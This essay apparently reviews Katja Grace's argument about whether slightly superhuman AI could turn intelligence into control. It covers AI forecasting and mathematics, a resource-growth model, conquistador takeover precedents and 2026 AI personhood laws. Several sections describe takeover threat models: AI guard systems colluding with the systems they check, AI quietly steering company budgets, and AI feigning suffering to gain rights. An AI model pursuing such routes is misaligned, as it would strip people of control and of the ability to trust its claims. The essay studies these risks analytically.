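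This is roughly what we would expect if there were little room to improve on a good market. But copying would produce the same pattern, and so would a test with too few questions to detect a small advantage.

Observers have changed their minds quickly. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had written a year earlier that AI couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions. By August, AI agents held five of the top ten places in an unfinished Metaculus tournament. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, thought they were close to human performance. In November, Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, wrote that AI equals or beats top humans on traditional questions. He thought it was still unclear how well AI would do on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

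Conditional questions matter more for power, because choosing between plans requires knowing what would happen under each one. Knowing only that a crash has a 10% chance, for example, isn't enough to decide what to do about it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has therefore survived so far, but only just. We would expect a draw with the best humans if human forecasters were near the ceiling, but also if AI were improving steadily and about to overtake them. The first explanation will look better only if the bots' scores stay near zero for several more seasons. Even if humans are near the ceiling, AI would be cheaper and faster. Alexander notes that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, so an AI with the same accuracy could check far more plans.

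### Mathematics and medicine

Grace explains in a footnote that in mathematics, a small lead over the best human can be a large lead over humanity. Suppose several people can solve problems of difficulty nine, but nobody can solve one of difficulty ten. If the harder problem can't be divided into easier pieces, all of human society can't solve it either. The first AI to solve one has surpassed everyone combined at that task, even though it is only slightly better than the best mathematician.

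The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, looks like a ten. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

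The proof fits Grace's point imperfectly. Alpöge guided the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end, so the proof also illustrates Grace's suggestion that people with AI tools may nearly keep up with AI agents. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a digest of AI news, mentions that on the same day, someone announced a human-only proof of a more general version. If that proof holds up, people didn't need AI to solve this ten. But the result shows that AI can now contribute to work at the edge of human ability, where adding more mathematicians had failed for 167 years.

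Most human achievements require more than intelligence. Grace's example is the Manhattan Project, which took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann's help. An AI somewhat better than von Neumann would still have needed the factories and the people, or substitutes for them.

Medicine has a different bottleneck, because researchers have to recruit patients, treat them and wait. A trial that tests whether a drug keeps people alive for three years takes at least three years, even if AI designed the drug in an hour. AI could still help a lot by picking better drugs to test, so that fewer trials fail. Grace imagined that if headroom turned out to be limited, science might have a brief golden age but would be "lightning fast" only where thinking had been the main obstacle, and she named medicine as an exception.

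An AI that needed new technology to gain power would face similar delays whenever it had to test something in the physical world. Those delays would probably be shorter than the ones in drug trials, though, because a drug company has to show that its product is safe and someone building a weapon doesn't.

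## Could AI turn greater intelligence into control anyway?

AI could turn greater intelligence into control if it earned much better returns than humans and kept them, or if powerful people acted on its behalf. Grace doubts that an early lead in control tends to grow, and also that greater intelligence tends to overcome such a lead. Both theories are hard to judge without an estimate of how fast each party's resources grow.

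### How long does a head start last?

Suppose humans hold 1,000 units of resources, which grow at 5% a year. An AI system holds 1 unit, which grows at 10% because the AI invests more cleverly. These numbers are purely illustrative. If growth is continuous, the time the AI needs to catch up is

years = ln(head start) ÷ (AI's growth rate − humans' growth rate).

Dividing the natural logarithm of 1,000, about 6.9, by 0.05 gives about 138 years. If the AI's holdings grew at 50% a year, it would catch up in about 15 years.

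The size of the head start matters much less than the difference in growth rates and the share of its earnings the AI keeps. At the original growth rates, a lead of a million to one would last 276 years, only twice as long as a lead of a thousand to one. If the AI's owner takes all the proceeds, the AI stays at 1 unit forever, however clever it is. If it earns 10% and its owner takes half, its holdings grow no faster than everyone else's. Even if it earned 50%, its holdings would grow at only 5% if its owner took nine-tenths.

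For an AI to take over gradually, then, intelligence must raise its returns by more than wealth and position raise humans' returns, and the AI must keep enough of what it earns. The example leaves out theft, conquest and persuasion, which could bring in resources much faster than investing.

### Where does human power come from?

Grace thinks humans are powerful mainly because they share their discoveries and accumulate them over generations. Without a society, she writes, human-level intelligence gets you "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes." She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Much of Bob's power came from intelligence, but mostly that of Alice and the people who came after her. Bob can also coordinate with others more easily, through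 instant messaging and banks, while Alice might go to an occasional meeting of several tribes.

If Grace is right, an AI twice as clever as any human could buy more of the technology that everyone else uses, but it wouldn't have technology twice as good. She estimates that anyone who expects one slightly superhuman mind to build better weapons than the Manhattan Project's whole workforce is off by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

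The comparison between Alice and Bob is better evidence about wealth than about power. Bob lives far more comfortably than Alice, but he may have less influence over his neighbors than a respected genius had over a small tribe.

AI may also be better than humans at using shared knowledge. Grace's best guess is that AI systems will easily beat people at absorbing recorded information and at coordinating, which would put them in a stronger position than their individual intelligence suggests. She is less sure about knowledge that nobody has written down. For example, people learn by copying one another's habits, and a factory's owner benefits from the thinking of the people who built it. Reading the whole internet wouldn't give an AI the factory, and whether it could get one depends on the actions available to it.

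AI systems can be copied, which weakens the Manhattan Project comparison. A company that has trained one slightly superhuman system can run as many copies as its computers allow, and a hundred thousand copies would match the size of the project's workforce. Grace's argument is about small numbers of AI systems, so the supply of computer chips may matter more than how clever each copy is.

### Will AI pass the threshold sooner or later?

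The reply to Grace that argued AI needs headroom in only a few tasks also rejects her focus on slightly superhuman AI. It argues that people will keep building more capable systems because they want things that are hard to get, such as an end to all disease. Competition also makes goals harder to achieve. For example, if one party uses a powerful AI to place its election ads, the other party has to beat that AI. On this argument, people will eventually want something harder to achieve than disempowering humanity, and they will build a system that can achieve it. They may have no warning, because methods for keeping AI under control could work up to some level of ability and then suddenly fail.

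This argument needs only some lead in intelligence to be large enough to be decisive, which Grace accepts, and AI to reach that lead. But it also assumes that one can rank very different goals by difficulty. Ending disease takes years of clinical trials, whereas taking over the world means defeating people who resist, so a system could be good enough for one and not the other. The reply concedes that its judgment of how difficult a goal must be before it becomes dangerous rests on intuition.

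One commenter objected that the threshold for takeover will rise too, because people will get better at controlling AI and can use some AI systems to keep others in check. The commenter compared AI systems to soldiers. A soldier with modern weapons is far more powerful than one with a sword, but still can't take over even a small city alone. Plotters have to recruit other soldiers in secret, and many coups fail because that is hard.

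In the growth example, better defenses correspond to a higher growth rate for humans. If the AI's holdings grow at 50% a year and the holdings of humans with AI tools grow at 40%, the AI needs 69 years to catch up instead of 15.

The comparison with soldiers fails if the AI systems guarding humans side with the AI systems they are supposed to guard against. Unlike soldiers, who are different people with different interests, AI systems may be copies of one another. The commenter thought the disagreement depended on whether AI systems would collude, and pointed out that making them more cooperative could therefore help or hurt.

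One of the reply's writers answered that AI would probably improve much faster than people get better at dealing with it. The writer also thought humans could lose control even if AI systems never colluded. Humans might own the whole economy on paper and rarely notice AI systems breaking the law, yet find it increasingly hard to get the outcomes they wanted. Grace counts property among humans' main advantages over AI, but it is worth much less to owners who can't tell what it is doing.

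### Numbers, speed and technology

Another reader thought Grace's points about society and tools would only delay the problem. The reader argued that if groups of people are more powerful than individuals, groups of AI systems will be too, and there may eventually be trillions of them. They will also use tools and invent new ones. Once they can start their own companies, they will need to trust only each other, so human distrust will no longer hold them back.

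The step about companies is too quick, because a company needs customers, suppliers and legal standing, which depend on people until AI runs most of the economy. But distrust of AI is a weak barrier if people don't know or don't care that an AI is making a company's decisions.

Businesses have a reason to take people out of their decisions, because AI can work faster without them. A commenter on Grace's post argued that a human would be a "third wheel" when AI systems improve themselves, because the systems think and communicate so much faster. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, shows how much the human part of a job can limit its speed. If that part takes a tenth of the time and can't be sped up, the whole job can never go more than ten times faster, no matter how fast the AI is.

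Grace expects this to matter mostly for brief, fast tasks. Someone who can multiply quickly in their head may save money on groceries, but for a big financial decision, anyone has time to use a calculator. She thinks people with AI tools could similarly keep up on large, one-off projects such as advanced science, but that AI agents would have a substantial advantage in fast-changing strategic situations. A struggle for control could easily be such a situation.

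A much shorter reply to Grace cited ribosomes, the machines in cells that build proteins from genetic instructions, as evidence that thinking alone can bring extraordinary power. The idea is presumably that a mind that understood proteins well enough could design powerful technology and have existing biological machinery build it. Ribosomes do show that such machinery is possible, but evolution produced them by trial and error, not by thinking. An AI would also still need a laboratory, or someone willing to use one for it.

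Destroying humanity might also take fewer resources than ruling it. Grace finds it unlikely on its face that AI would rapidly destroy the world, because nothing else has. The reader who expected AI companies replied that small groups of people could probably already start several deadly pandemics at once, and that hardly anyone competent seems to be trying. If so, our survival so far is better evidence that few people want to destroy the world than that doing so would be hard. An AI that wanted to survive would still need something to keep its computers running afterward.

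### Can a small force take over a large society?

Small groups have sometimes overcome enormous head starts. Kokotajlo describes three cases from the early 1500s in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, an essay for AI Impacts that Grace commented on in draft.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. By 1521 he had conquered the Aztec Empire, which had several million people. Francisco Pizarro reached the larger Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, took the emperor hostage and gave orders through him. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand soldiers, and by 1513 he had carried out a plan to seize strategic ports around the Indian Ocean. In several battles, his enemies had more cannons than he did.

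Kokotajlo concludes that a force with a tiny share of the world's resources can occasionally conquer large parts of it with only moderately better technology and cunning. The conquistadors did this even though they fought among themselves and knew little about the places they invaded. An AI might therefore be able to take over without godlike technology or the ability to persuade anyone of anything.

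These cases are strong evidence that starting resources don't determine who wins, but they don't show that intelligence does. Kokotajlo attributes the conquistadors' success to technology and diplomatic skill, and he attributes the skill to experience. The Portuguese had been taking ports around Africa for more than a century, and Pizarro could learn from Cortés. Kokotajlo doubts that the three were simply exceptional commanders, because so much talent is unlikely to have come from one small region. An AI might make up for inexperience with intelligence, but we can't learn from these cases whether it would.

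The conquistadors also had several of the advantages on Grace's list. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and 80,000 to 200,000 local allies. Pizarro got close to the Inca emperor by saying he came in peace. Kokotajlo suggests that both men may have gained an audience partly because they claimed to represent a large state.

But Cortés won those allies after he arrived, by finding people who resented Aztec rule. An AI that lacks money, allies and trust could likewise acquire them if it had enough political skill. This seems to me the most serious problem for Grace's argument, though it applies less to an AI that is only slightly better at politics than we are.

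Readers objected that disease explains the conquests. Kokotajlo replied that smallpox reached the Aztec capital after Cortés had fled it, and that it also struck Cortés's allies. Plague played no part in Afonso's success. Kokotajlo thinks disease may have helped the Spanish by causing chaos they could exploit.

Kokotajlo's choice of cases is a bigger weakness. He says he isn't a historian, and he found Afonso by looking for a third success to go with the other two. He says the conquistadors had few failures, but he didn't systematically count the small forces that tried to conquer large states and lost. One reader offered Japan as a contrasting case. In the 1850s it faced Western powers with much better technology, and it modernized its economy and military without being conquered.

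In one of Kokotajlo's AI scenarios, people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and the advisers somehow become the real rulers. The advisers would not need property or votes of their own, because their human allies would have both.

### What is AI allowed to own and do in 2026?

Some American states are denying AI legal rights before any AI system has much use for them. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists laws against AI personhood passed in Idaho, North Dakota and Utah between 2022 and 2024. Tennessee's governor signed another in April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026). That law generally excludes AI, software and machines from the definition of "person" in the state's code, according to LegiList's summary, *SB 837*.

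An Ohio bill, still pending in June, would go further. It would bar AI systems from owning property, leading a business, marrying or bearing liability (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). Oklahoma's House voted 94 to 2 in March for a bill to deny AI personhood. Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, told reporters that AI should not have "any more rights than a hammer would" (Straight Arrow News, *States rush to deny AI personhood*). The bill apparently didn't become law. HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations* (2026) named a law about AI in schools as one of the state's few AI regulations, and Maynard hoped to bring back some of his ideas.

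This resembles the world Grace imagined, in which AI systems own nothing and can't vote. But denying AI personhood doesn't stop a company from letting an AI system place orders or manage a budget. The AI may then decide where the company's money goes. For an AI that wanted influence, that could be nearly as useful as owning the money, until someone checked its decisions.

California has restricted some decisions by AI. *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026) describes laws that bar employers from relying solely on AI to discipline or fire people and bar lawyers from handing core work, such as drafting briefs, to AI. Another law protects doctors' freedom to use their own judgment when AI tools are involved in a patient's care. These rules keep people involved, but a manager who approves every recommendation without reading it adds little human control.

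Corporations suggest that an organization can have legal rights and more-than-human abilities without taking over. Grace points out that much of the case for AI risk would apply to them too, since they pursue goals that don't match humanity's, seek power and can do things no individual can. They cause problems, but people mostly keep them in check. The reply to Grace argues that corporations consist of people, who are hard to coordinate and only partly share their employer's goals, so corporations can't increase their abilities as far as AI might. This difference is real, but its size depends partly on how well AI systems would coordinate, which nobody knows yet.

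AI systems might also prefer to work within the law. Barnett, in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, thinks that probably no individual AI will ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He expects AI systems with their own goals to join society and campaign for legal rights. The commenter who compared AI systems to soldiers suggested that AI systems might work for humans out of self-interest, because humans own most of the property.

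That arrangement would protect humans only while trading with them was worth more than taking what they had. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* points out that the usual argument for gains from trade assumes that both parties continue to exist. Horses could still do useful work after engines arrived, but their work wasn't always worth the price of the hay needed to keep them alive. Unlike horses, people make the laws and own the land, but this protects them only as long as they can enforce those laws.

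### What if AI systems say they are suffering?

The danger in Grace's scenario is that AI systems will persuade people to hand over power by claiming to be an oppressed minority. People in 2026 would be more receptive to such claims than she imagined. The Regulatory Review cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25 to 30% chance that AI systems will have some form of "inner experience" within a decade. Anthropic calls the moral status of its own model "deeply uncertain." Its researchers have found emotion-like structures that influence the model's behavior, but they caution that this doesn't show whether the model feels anything. However, no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory.

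An AI system could suffer and still be dangerous if it had power. People who took its suffering seriously could forbid cruel treatment without letting it vote or own property. Grace's scenario becomes dangerous when people trust an AI because they sympathize with it.

Tony Rost, who wrote the Regulatory Review article, objects that none of the personhood laws has an expiry date or a procedure for considering new scientific evidence. This would make it harder for a manipulative AI to gain rights, but also for one that really was suffering. Legislators can still repeal the laws, though, and voters can press them to. An AI seeking rights would also have to overcome concerns unrelated to consciousness. The sponsor of Oklahoma's measure, for example, wanted to stop companies from blaming their accidents on AI, which they could do even if the AI were conscious.
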